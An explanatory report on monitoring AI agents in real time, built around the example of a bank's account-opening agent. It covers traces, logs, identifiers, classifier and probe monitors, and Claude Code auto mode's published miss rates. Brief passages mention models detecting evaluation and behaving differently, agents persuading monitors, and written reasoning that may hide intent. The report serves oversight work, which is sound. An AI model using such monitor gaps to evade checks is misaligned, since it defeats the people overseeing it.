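# Monitoring AI agents in real time and spotting the societal vulnerabilities they create

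## What is an AI agent, and what would monitoring it and its effects involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools, with limited supervision from a person. Most agents today run on a language model, as chatbots do. Where a chatbot would draft an email for its user to send, an agent with access to the mail account can send it itself. Most use of agents so far is in software development. Stein (2026) found in *How are AI agents used?* that tools for changing things, rather than looking them up or analysing them, grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

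There is no agreed boundary between agents and other software. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the more distant the goals it pursues, and the less a person specifies how to reach them. A system that plans and books a holiday has more agency than an image classifier, which has little. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), an early white paper from OpenAI, takes a similar view and adds the ability to cope with unexpected circumstances. For monitoring, the degree of agency matters more than the label, because people stop observing the steps they no longer carry out themselves.

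As agents spread, an agent may do something it should not do. The people and institutions that use agents may also become easier to harm, even where every agent does its job.

### One run, from goal to result

Opening a bank account is a convenient example because it involves a regulated sequence of checks, and several banks have begun to hand parts of it to agents. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses an agent platform to research prospective private-banking clients. The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private banking clients, speed up onboarding* reports that the median time to open such an account is now 15 business days, down from more than 30. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* describes agents at Goldman Sachs that review documents, extract the names of people and companies, and assess questions such as whether a spouse who co-owns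 a company needs a separate check.

A bank could go further and let an agent open ordinary accounts by itself, with staff handling only the doubtful cases. The technical components have existed for some time. *The Agentic Bank* (Jarvis, 2025) announced tools from the British bank Griffin that let an agent open accounts and make payments, at that point only in a test environment.

A customer applies for a current account by submitting a form, a passport scan and a utility bill. The bank's software starts a run by giving the agent the goal of opening the account if the checks allow it, along with instructions that include when it must stop and call a person. The language model uses the goal and instructions to produce a plan. The agent will read the documents, run the checks that BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* lists for this kind of work (identity, sanctions, fraud, credit),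 and then either open the account or refer the case.

A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to carry out the plan. A tool is a function that an agent can call to read from or change something outside itself. The model outputs a request that names the tool and supplies the inputs, such as a sanctions search with a name and a date of birth. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then produces its next request. If the address on the utility bill does not match the form, that request may be a message asking the customer for another document, a step that nobody scripted for this applicant. Once the customer replies and the checks come back clear, the agent calls a tool that creates the account, then one that files a record of the decision. Incore, a Swiss bank, has tested much of this process with two technology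 companies. The Paypers' *Kyndryl, Incore Bank, Google Cloud pilot agentic AI KYC* reports that agents in their proof of concept extracted and validated customer data, scored the risk and wrote a decision record for compliance staff. The companies claim up to 99% accuracy, but only for the data extraction.

Stein sorts tools by their direct effect. In this run, the sanctions search is a perception tool, a risk calculator would be a reasoning tool, and the function that creates the account is an action tool. The tools and the permissions on them determine the agent's action space, the set of things it can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes action space from autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps. For example, the bank may let the agent decide which document to request next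 but withhold any tool that moves money, so no reasoning error can by itself produce a payment.

The trace is the ordered record of one run: the model calls, the tool calls, the data the agent accessed and the results. A fairly simple application might leave twenty entries. Two organisations stand behind them. The provider is the company that develops the model or agent and offers it to others; the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the bank. (Usage varies, and Chan and colleagues call the first of these the developer.)

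### Monitoring an agent and monitoring a society

Monitoring the bank's agent in real time involves judging whether each action is acceptable when the agent takes it, such as whether the evidence in the trace justifies opening an account. Monitoring the population that uses agents involves tracking whether people or institutions are becoming easier to harm. For example, the bank might no longer be able to check its customers if the agent stopped working.

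Official work on monitoring mostly addresses the agent itself. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cover only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models, explaining that this keeps the task tractable. One of their six categories of monitoring is called "large-scale impacts", but it covers measurements of the system's own properties that have wide effects downstream.

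Monitoring a society requires a few more terms. A hazard is something that could cause damage, such as an outage at the company that supplies the bank's model. A societal vulnerability is a condition that makes a population or institution more easily harmed, whether or not harm has occurred, such as a shortage of staff who can check a passport without the agent. Harm is the damage itself, as when customers wait weeks for an account or a money launderer gets one. An indicator is a quantity that someone tracks over time because they think it reveals a vulnerability, for instance the number of applications staff can process in a day unaided. Security engineers use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a weakness that lets an attacker take over or undermine a system, as do Shavit and colleagues.

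Dependence means relying on AI so much that its loss or failure would cause harm that could not be repaired quickly. A courier who has followed a navigation app for years and cannot finish the day's deliveries when the phone dies depends on the app. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. A shopping assistant manipulates an anxious customer if it invents a deadline, but not if it reports the real closing date of a sale, though both may lead to the same purchase. In a correlated failure, many systems fail at the same time or in the same way because they share something. For example, when a card network goes down, cards stop working at every shop on the street at once.

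### How a vulnerability can grow behind acceptable traces

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a day and the agent refers 1% of them, or ten, to staff. In the first year, those ten go to officers who have each done thousands of checks by hand. When some of those officers retire, their replacements see a few unusual cases a day but never the ordinary ones from which their predecessors learned what a normal application looks like. The bank also realizes that it doesn't need forty people to handle ten cases a day.

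An auditor who reads every trace from these years finds nothing to object to, because the agent read the documents, searched the lists and reached defensible decisions. The traces don't record the staff's skill, so they can't show it declining. One morning the provider has to withdraw a faulty update, and 1,000 applications arrive at a desk that has enough people and experience to handle only ten.

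Shavit and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a few staff catch the errors of a loan-approval chatbot that normally fails 1% of the time, until a rare fault takes down every copy at once. They also point to a problem that seems hard for managers to escape. Because the fault is rare, routine operation gives little sign of it, and employees who worry about it will struggle to justify the cost of spare staff. They warn that human expertise may eventually disappear altogether. IMDA added the loss of tradecraft to the May 2026 version of its framework as a business continuity issue.

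Other weaknesses lie outside the bank. If a dozen banks run agents on the same model, a style of forged utility bill that passes at one bank may well pass at all twelve, and each bank's traces will show a document that looked genuine. Chan and colleagues make the same point about hiring. If an agent screens applicants, interviews them and assesses the people it hired, a bias in that agent could be hard to detect within one company, and its worst effects might be visible only in a comparison of many companies.

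There is little evidence so far for the mechanism described here. OCBC's private bank had taken on around 50 clients through its platform in the first five months, with relationship managers still involved, which is far too little use for anyone to have lost their skills. Stein describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical and not yet realised. The bank example shows only that clean traces are no evidence that the vulnerability is absent.

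### Why testing before release settles neither question

A bank should test its agents, because testing can show that an agent fails often or lacks some ability altogether. But a pass is weaker evidence than it may appear. Rao and colleagues note that most tests take place in controlled settings, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a test only samples its behaviour. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently the rest of the time.

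Longer runs are more likely to go wrong because small error rates compound. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a run of twenty steps will be entirely right about 82% of the time, and a run of fifty about 60%. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing each subtask separately, which would give the bank the error rate for a single step. Those tests would not show whether errors cluster or whether the agent recovers from them. Shavit and colleagues see few better ways to find that out than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

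The system the bank runs also differs from the one the provider tested. Deployers and users retrain models for their own purposes, connect them to new tools, and add software that structures how they pursue a goal. Chan and colleagues point out that tests before deployment do not account for these changes. The provider never saw this bank's instructions or its sanctions tool. The bank can test those itself, but forgers adapt to whatever checks a bank uses.

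The societal question poses a more basic difficulty, because on the day of release the vulnerability doesn't exist yet. The staff still have their skills, and few other banks use the model. The vulnerability develops with adoption, and a good test result may even speed it up, because a more reliable agent leaves fewer cases for the staff and weakens the argument for keeping those staff. Chan and colleagues describe such effects as delayed and diffuse, and think that noticing them may require long-term tracking of how much people use agents and for what.

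### During the run, or afterwards

Real-time monitoring examines behaviour early enough to intervene in the same run, while review after the fact examines the trace once the run is over. Suppose the agent passed over a near match in the sanctions search. A real-time monitor, which may be software or a person, can hold the request to create the account before it runs. A reviewer can find the mistake in the trace the next morning, but by then the account exists and money may have passed through it. Agents can take several consequential steps in quick succession before anyone notices, which strengthens the case for catching the first.

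The choice depends largely on whether the bank can undo the action. Shavit and colleagues would require a person's approval before actions too important to risk, such as a large irreversible payment, and would accept a ledger that the user reads later for actions that are easier to reverse. But a person who must approve many actions has to approve each one quickly, with less thought. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and its levels of human involvement range from approving every action to observing, with a possible audit afterwards.

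Later review lets the reviewer compare many runs, an advantage that faster review cannot provide. For example, six applications may each include a utility bill that looks plausible on its own, but comparing the bills shows that all six have the same customer number.

Neither method measures how much the officers' skills are fading. For that, the bank would have to switch the agent off for a batch of applications, plant some forgeries among them, and record how long the staff take and how many forgeries they miss. Repeating this test every year would yield an indicator. To guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, IMDA suggests an indicator that takes less effort, which is to track how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. The bank would have to interpret the override rate carefully, because it falls both when the agent improves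 and when staff stop checking the agent's work.

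## Who can see what an agent does?

A bank that uses an agent to open accounts can see more of each run than anyone else, but not all of it, because the language model usually runs on another company's computers and the sanctions search may belong to a third company. The applicant sees only a few messages and a decision. Whether someone catches a bad action in time depends on which of these parties sees it and whether that party can stop the agent.

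### From the model provider to the applicant

If the bank rents access to its model, the bank's software sends the provider the model's input at each step, and the provider's computers send back the output. The provider can read the bank's instructions, the applicant's details and every request for a tool. But it doesn't run the tools, so if the model requests a new account, the provider can't tell whether the account was created until a later call includes the result. The provider can also refuse to process a call or suspend the bank's access.

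Because the provider serves many banks, it is better placed than any one of them to notice the same forged utility bill at all twelve. To do that, it would have to compare what different customers send, and some customers don't want it to keep their text at all. Chan and colleagues found that several cloud companies already offered business customers language models without logging, while still checking for abuse as the text passed through. Google's version, however, kept logs for 72 hours.

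The bank, as deployer, can record the whole trace because its own software forwards every tool request and receives every result. It also sets the permissions and can hold any action before it runs. But it can't see how the sanctions company reached an answer, or what agents at other banks are doing.

The sanctions company receives a name and a date of birth. It can refuse the request or limit how many requests it accepts, but it doesn't know what the search is for. If it returns a near match that the agent passes over, the company will never find out. The operator of an ordinary website may know even less, because an agent that works through a web browser can look like a human visitor.

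A cloud host, the company that rents out the computers an agent or its model runs on, knows how much computing each customer uses and when. By default it doesn't know what the computing is for. It can shut the machines down, but that would also stop anything else the customer runs on them.

The user is the person who gives the agent its goal, such as a shopper with a shopping assistant. Users see the goal, any requests for approval and the result, and they can usually stop the agent if they realise something is wrong. They may know little about what the agent does in between. The people an agent deals with see the least, and may not know they are dealing with an agent.

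| Vantage point | What it sees | What it misses | How it can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, and the model's output | What the tools did, unless a later call includes the result | Refuse a call or suspend access |
| Deployer | The whole trace, if its software records it | Events inside other companies, and other deployers' runs | Hold an action, withdraw a permission or stop the run |
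| Tool or website operator | Requests to its own service | The goal, the other steps and what the agent does with the answer | Refuse or limit requests |
| Cloud host | Which customer uses how much computing, and when | By default, the purpose of the computing | Shut down the machines |
| User | The goal, requests for approval and the result | Most of the steps in between | Refuse approval or stop the agent |
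| People the agent deals with | Messages and decisions that reach them | Nearly everything else | Complain, or refuse to deal with the agent |

The people in the last row have the least power to intervene but are often the ones who notice a failure. In Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), a survey of large organisations, 52% of the people who build agents said they discover problems through customer complaints. Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring data and AI, so it has an interest in such findings.

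Better records at the bank would not necessarily help those customers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that even an exhaustive trace may be unintelligible to a user or unavailable to a third party the agent has harmed. It distinguishes a trace from accountability evidence. If the agent turns down an applicant, a trace might show the time of the refusal and the tool that issued it, while accountability evidence would connect the refusal to the policy behind it, the person responsible and a procedure the applicant could use to have it reversed.

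### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues set out three measures that would give these parties a better view: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Each comes in more and less intrusive forms, and they offer them as options to study, without calling for immediate adoption. Their starting point is centralised deployment, in which a company runs the agent for its users and so has access to everything that goes in and out. (They call that company the deployer, and include companies that serve only the underlying model. In the bank example, the provider and the bank would have to divide the work.)

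An agent identifier is a mark that shows others that an agent is acting. The least intrusive kind shows only that some agent is involved, perhaps through a line that the software adds to each web request. A more informative identifier is unique to one agent and links to an "agent card", a document that might list the agent's goal, its tools and permissions, past incidents, test results and the people responsible for it, possibly including the user. Designers also have to choose which outputs carry the mark and who can see it. They could mark only significant actions such as purchases, and show the mark to the bank that handles a payment but not to the shop.

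The more detailed kind of identifier would be useful after a fraud. If victims report that an agent has run a financial scam, a regulator could take the identifier from the transactions, use it to find the agent's card, and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. This works only if the identifier is still there, and users who want to hide an agent can easily remove some kinds, such as watermarks in images.

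Real-time monitoring doesn't require anyone to store what the agent did, so it can be less intrusive than it sounds. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful messages without keeping the chat. The simplest version checks for clear violations, such as using a forbidden tool or exceeding a usage cap. A later section covers harder judgements. A more intrusive version combines information about many agents. For example, thousands of agents moving money quickly between accounts at once could overload a payment system, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. To spot this, the monitor would need identifiers that show which agents took part.

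Activity logs range from summaries or samples to a complete record of a run, and both the deployer and the tool operator can keep them. The bank's log would show how a sanctions result affected the agent's decision, while the sanctions company's log would show how agents from all its customers use the search. Some logs need to be kept after an agent is shut down, because a user can start another with the same memory and goal. An investigator who has only the new agent's log would not see what the first agent did. An agent may also start other agents to do parts of its task, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when one had done so.

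Engineers have since built a stronger identifier for the web. Anyone can copy a name from one web request into another, so a plain label on a request is weak evidence of who sent it. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing web requests, the company behind an agent creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key. Chan had already suggested, in a summary of the work, that a bank could demand such a signature before letting an agent use its services.

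A website can't tell from a signature what the user asked the agent to do, or whether the agent is doing it properly. It also can't conclude that an unsigned request came from a person. Agent registries let the website look up who is responsible for an agent. How reliable that information is depends on the checks the registry's operator makes before adding an entry.

Outsiders could also learn about an agent from what its developer publishes. But the 2025 AI Agent Index, which documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers, found that most of the developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

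### What a useful log entry contains

According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, an agent's log usually covers model calls, tool calls, anything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, and each point where it chose between courses of action. A good log also links every action to whatever led to it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) adds that the software should record information such as the agent's objectives, constraints and permissions before the run begins. Without these records, a reviewer could see what the agent did but not whether anyone had allowed it. The framework also calls for recording human approvals, overrides and corrections during the run.

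For the step at which the bank's agent opens an account, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 4471, step 17, following step 16 |
| Time | Started 09:14:07, finished 09:14:08 |
| Agent | Account-opening agent, with the versions of its software and model |
| Tool and inputs | Create account; applicant 88213; current account |
| Result | Account created |
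| Information relied on | Identity check from step 6; sanctions result from step 9, using that morning's list |
| Permission | May open current accounts when all checks are clear |
| Human approval | Not required |
| Outside reference | Sanctions company's request number, S-90233 |

The row on what information the agent relied on is easy to leave out, but a failure can start there. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves an outdated memory at step 3 and doesn't fail until step 18. Someone who looks only at step 18 will see a reasonable decision based on wrong information. A search can also run without an error and still mislead. If the agent misspells the applicant's name, the sanctions search will correctly report that the misspelt name is not on the list.

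Companies can record all this in many formats, which makes their logs hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open project, defines a common format for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, a set of labels and a link to the operation that triggered it. The bank's sanctions search would be one span, and the whole run would be a tree of spans. The project has been adding conventions for generative AI to this format, so that different products describe model calls and tool calls in the same way.

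OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, published in 2025, argued that without such a standard, companies could become tied to the format of one vendor or framework (a ready-made software library for building agents). At the time, some frameworks created records themselves and others relied on separate monitoring tools. A common format makes records easier to read together, but it can't supply missing information. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that the spans don't capture where a piece of reasoning came from or how up to date the agent's memory was, so the bank itself would have to add the row on the information the agent relied on.

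### How a run gets lost between companies

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the records of a bank's onboarding agent are split among different companies, which don't share their parts.

Suppose the sanctions company passes difficult names to its own agent, which consults another firm's database of company owners. The bank records its run as 4471, the sanctions company files the search as S-90233, and the database firm gives its part a third number. A month later, the bank discovers that it has opened an account for someone on a sanctions list, but its log shows only that the search came back clear.

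If the bank recorded the number S-90233, the sanctions company can find the search immediately. If it didn't, the two companies have to match their records by name and time. That may work for an unusual name, but it may fail if another bank searched for the same common name in the same minute, or if the companies' clocks are out of sync. The sanctions company has the same problem with the database firm, which has no record of the bank. So it may be impossible to reconstruct the run even if all three kept perfect logs of their own work.

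The technical solution is simple. The bank's software creates one run number and sends it with every request, and each company logs the number and passes it on. OpenTelemetry already provides an identifier for this purpose. Engineers can make every program within one company use it, but when several companies are involved, each has to accept a number from outside, store it, and agree to answer questions about it later. That agreement seems the hardest to get, because the log that explains a failure may also show who was to blame.

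### What companies record in practice

Many companies cannot reliably monitor even their own agents. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that enterprises need for monitoring. A deployer is at the centre of a run, but that position helps it little if its software does not record what happens.

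*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes an extreme case, a platform for hosting agents called Agentverse. Its operators kept only recent log messages, which developers had to request repeatedly and read through. Developers could not search older records or follow a run step by step, and they received no alert when an agent behaved unexpectedly. Other products, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, already offered step-by-step traces, so a lack of technology does not explain Agentverse's limits.

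Monte Carlo's survey suggests that large companies have problems too. Only 47% of the 165 builders said they could easily trace a failure from end to end, and 62% named the agent's behaviour, such as how it used its tools, as a blind spot. Among builders who had deployed agents quickly, 63% had discovered one accessing data or systems they hadn't known about. Senior leaders were more confident, and 82% said they had clear authority to intervene. That authority is of limited use if they don't know what an agent can access, and half of them had made the same discovery as the builders.

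A larger survey suggests confusion about who should monitor AI. Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering workers in ten countries, and Cisco published the results in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 38% said their organisation had not decided who is responsible for AI monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was responsible for it.

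Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers would see a performance fault, and the security team would see what looks like an attack. If each team has only its own records, both may spend the first hour investigating the wrong thing.

In the same survey, 57% of respondents said monitoring cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and half had received a surprise bill during the year. These figures appear to cover all their systems, so they don't show the cost of monitoring an agent. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports a more relevant finding, that 56% of respondents could not measure basic qualities of an AI system's work, such as how good its responses were. Like Monte Carlo, the company that ran the survey sells a solution to the problems it found, and respondents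 were describing their own organisations. The results are therefore better evidence that these problems are common than of how common they are.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent makes twenty model calls per application and each adds a page of text. Because each call includes all the text so far, a log that stores every call in full will contain 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 pages per application, even though the final text is only twenty pages long. At 1,000 applications a day, the log would grow by 210,000 pages daily.

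Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for this bank, however. At 3,000 characters a page, the text would take up about 630 megabytes a day, and software that stored only the new page from each call would need about a tenth of that. The scanned documents would probably take up more room than the text. Cost becomes more serious when agents run for thousands of steps, and when the bank pays for software or people to examine the logs as well as keep them.

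### When someone runs an agent on their own machines

The arrangements described so far depend on a provider or deployer running the agent on someone else's behalf. An open-weight model can be run without one, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it themselves. Chan and colleagues call this decentralised deployment.

A fraudster might run such a model at home and have an agent forge utility bills and apply for bank accounts. The model's provider can't read the text, count the runs or suspend access, and if the fraudster owns the computer, there is no cloud host. The fraudster is both deployer and user, so the only complete trace belongs to the person with the strongest reason to delete it. Nobody else can see the agent forging the bills. The first outsider with any evidence is the bank that receives an application, and it has only a form and a document that may look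 genuine.

In 2024 Chan and colleagues thought that companies serving agents or models probably accounted for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through such companies and renting a model was often more convenient than running one. That reasoning weakens as downloadable models improve. The estimate is also hard to check, because private runs don't appear in any company's usage figures.

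Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud hosts could look for very large deployments and ask those customers to prove that they monitor their agents. This could expose an operation running thousands of agents on rented computers. But computing use is a poor guide to harm, and a fraudster who needs only a few agents would look like any other small customer. The proposal also poses a serious threat to privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that because a few companies dominate cloud computing, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

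Intervening at the tools is more promising, since even a private agent has to contact someone else's service to open an account or move money. The bank could require a signed identifier from every agent. But the fraudster's agent can avoid this by filling in the ordinary web form as a person would, and the bank can't reject all unsigned applications without turning away its human customers. The bank could demand proof that the applicant is human, but this agent produces forged identity documents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and don't fully resolve it.

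The requirement should work better for services that don't need to admit anonymous visitors. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Such a platform could require identification from every customer, whether human or agent, and this would burden the public much less than requiring it on every website.

If many services accepted only agents from approved companies, people might have to use an agent that served them badly, for example one that couldn't work in their language. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues propose free, open-source software that would let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves. An independent body could certify the identifiers, much as the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites. The fraudster could presumably get a certificate too. The bank could then block the certified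 identifier, but if certificates are free and issued automatically, the fraudster could easily get another.

Another proposal is for the law to reduce people's liability for harm caused by their private agents if they had adopted visibility measures. This would give a small company with an open-weight customer-service agent a good reason to keep logs and use identifiers. The company has assets to lose, needs payment services and other tools to accept its agent, and has no particular wish to hide. A fraudster expects never to be found, so reduced liability offers little incentive.

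## How does a real-time monitor work, and what does it cost?

A real-time monitor checks an agent's request to use a tool before ordinary software runs it. The bank's software, for example, captures the request to create an account, scores it and compares the score with a threshold, then either allows the action or intervenes. People review some of the results later.

### From a tool request to a decision

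Capture means collecting what the monitor will examine. The bank could include the request, the applicant's form, the results of earlier checks and the agent's explanation of what it is doing, but including everything can make a monitor worse. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's explanations and the results of its tools, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. They worried that an agent could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and a version that kept the extra text did worse in their tests.

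Scoring can use rules or a model. A rule might block any request to create an account if the run contains no sanctions search. Rules take little computing power and are easy to audit, but nobody can write one that recognises every forged utility bill. For harder judgements, engineers use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. The classifier may be a language model with written instructions.

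A linear probe is a classifier that needs much less computation. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Only the company running the model has the activations, so a bank that rents its model would have to rely on the provider for this kind of check.

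The monitor flags any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful actions flagged, but also the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions flagged. The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. The bank can use a low threshold if a flag only leads to a more careful check, but not if it means turning a customer away.

To intervene, the software can block the action, pause the run until a slower check finishes, or ask a person. The run can continue after a block. Claude Code, for example, tells the agent why it refused the action and instructs it to look for a safer approach, so a false positive usually results in one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

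Reviewers then decide whether the alerts were correct, and the bank can use their decisions to adjust its rules and threshold. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that someone reviewing an onboarding alert has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one. Deciding this requires knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

Monitors that companies describe as real-time differ greatly in speed. Claude Code's monitor finishes its check before the action runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slower system for agents in the company's own training and testing. Classifiers that use the model's activations check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine it at greater length. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.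 For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so this part of the system can cut a bad run short but may not prevent the first harmful action.

### One action, a whole run or the agent's reasoning

A check on a single action is fast and can stop that action before it happens, but it can miss a harmful run made up of steps that each look harmless. The bank's agent may have good reason to open a customer's file or to send a message to an outside address. If it opens the file and then sends the message, it may be leaking the file.

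A check on the whole sequence can catch this, but by the time a pattern appears, some of the steps have already happened. It also takes more computation, because the monitor has to process a longer record each time. Claude Code compromises by checking sequences at certain points. When its agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the classifier examines the instruction as it is sent and the second agent's full history when the results come back. If the history looks suspicious, the software attaches a warning to the results. Detecting patterns that appear only across many agents requires looking at those agents' records together.

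Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor may find a harmful plan before the agent carries out any of it. But developers report that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports this for GPT-6 Astra. Checks on actions don't have this problem, because a model that hides its intention still has to request the tool. However, they miss cases where the action looks harmless and only the reasoning shows its purpose. Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of check as complementary.

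### Looking for unusual numbers

A monitor can also track statistics about a run, such as its speed, its cost and how often users complain, without examining the text. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes a method that groups about 15 such metrics under five headings: capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact.

The method first puts all the metrics on the same scale by calculating z = (m − μ)/σ for each one, where m is the current value and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over a recent window, by default 80 steps. A z of 3 means the metric is three standard deviations above its recent average. The method then combines these values into one score for each heading and applies two tests.

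The first test compares each score S with its moving average θ. At every step, the new θ is 0.25 times the current score plus 0.75 times the old θ, and a large gap between S and θ raises an alert. The second test combines the five scores into a Mahalanobis distance, D² = (S − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(S − μ), where S is now the list of all five scores, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ describes how the scores usually vary together. Suppose the bank's agent normally takes longer over applications with more documents. Short runs and thick files are both common, but a short run on a thick file is unusual. A measure of this kind can detect that combination even when neither number is unusual on its own.

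Shukla tested the method on simulated workflows with four kinds of injected anomaly, including agents that drifted from their goal and sudden rises in tool use. In the goal-drift test, it detected the problem in 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits on each metric. Its false positive rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed limits. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of all the anomalies, however, the method flagged 7.5% of normal events, compared with 18.6% for fixed limits. The monitoring added less than 3% to the cost of the workflow.

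These results come from simulation, and the same person designed both the anomalies and the detector. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a real office assistant, and two people labelled the anomalies in them, but the paper gives no separate results for those events. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. The text gives the time saved over fixed limits as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across the anomaly types, while the goal-drift figures imply 6.7 seconds. If an agent deteriorates slowly enough, the moving average will shift with it and no alarm will sound. The paper gives some reason to test metrics jointly, but it doesn't show how well the method would work at a bank.

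### How much monitoring an agent needs

Monitoring every agent this closely would be wasteful. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) bases the decision about which agents to monitor in real time on three factors: stakes, reversibility and affordances. The case for monitoring is stronger when a failure could have serious consequences, when the agent's actions are hard to undo, and when its design enables it to do more, such as choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions.

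Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meetings with one that runs compliance checks. Applying the three factors to a note-taker and to the bank's agent gives something like this:

| | Meeting-notes agent | Account-opening agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low: it summarises routine discussions | High: it handles identity documents and financial data in a regulated business |
| Reversibility | High: anyone who attended can correct the notes | Mixed: the bank can close an account but may not recover money that has passed through it |
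| Affordances | Narrow: a fixed workflow and no memory of earlier meetings | Broad: it chooses its next step and combines several tools |
| Suitable monitoring | Occasional samples, after the fact | A check before each account opens, checks across steps, and a person for doubtful cases |

Small changes in how a company uses an agent can change the result. If the note-taker emails its summary to everyone invited, it takes an action that Partnership on AI classes as irreversible. If the meeting was about dismissing an employee, the stakes are no longer low either. The bank should therefore assess each use of an agent, and reassess it when adding a tool.

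Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who use it. Srikumar and Nguyen say that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor. If so, a company may well monitor a harmless agent thoroughly because doing so is cheap, and leave a dangerous one unmonitored.

### Auto mode, a monitor in daily use

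Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions. It allows requests that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can undo. Most other requests go to a classifier, which was at first a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier first gives a one-token answer, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it examines the request again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

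Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier earlier in 2026:

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool requests | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false positives, but it also clears some actions that the first had rightly flagged. The 17% is the most informative figure but also the least certain. It represents about nine misses, and with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% by chance alone. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

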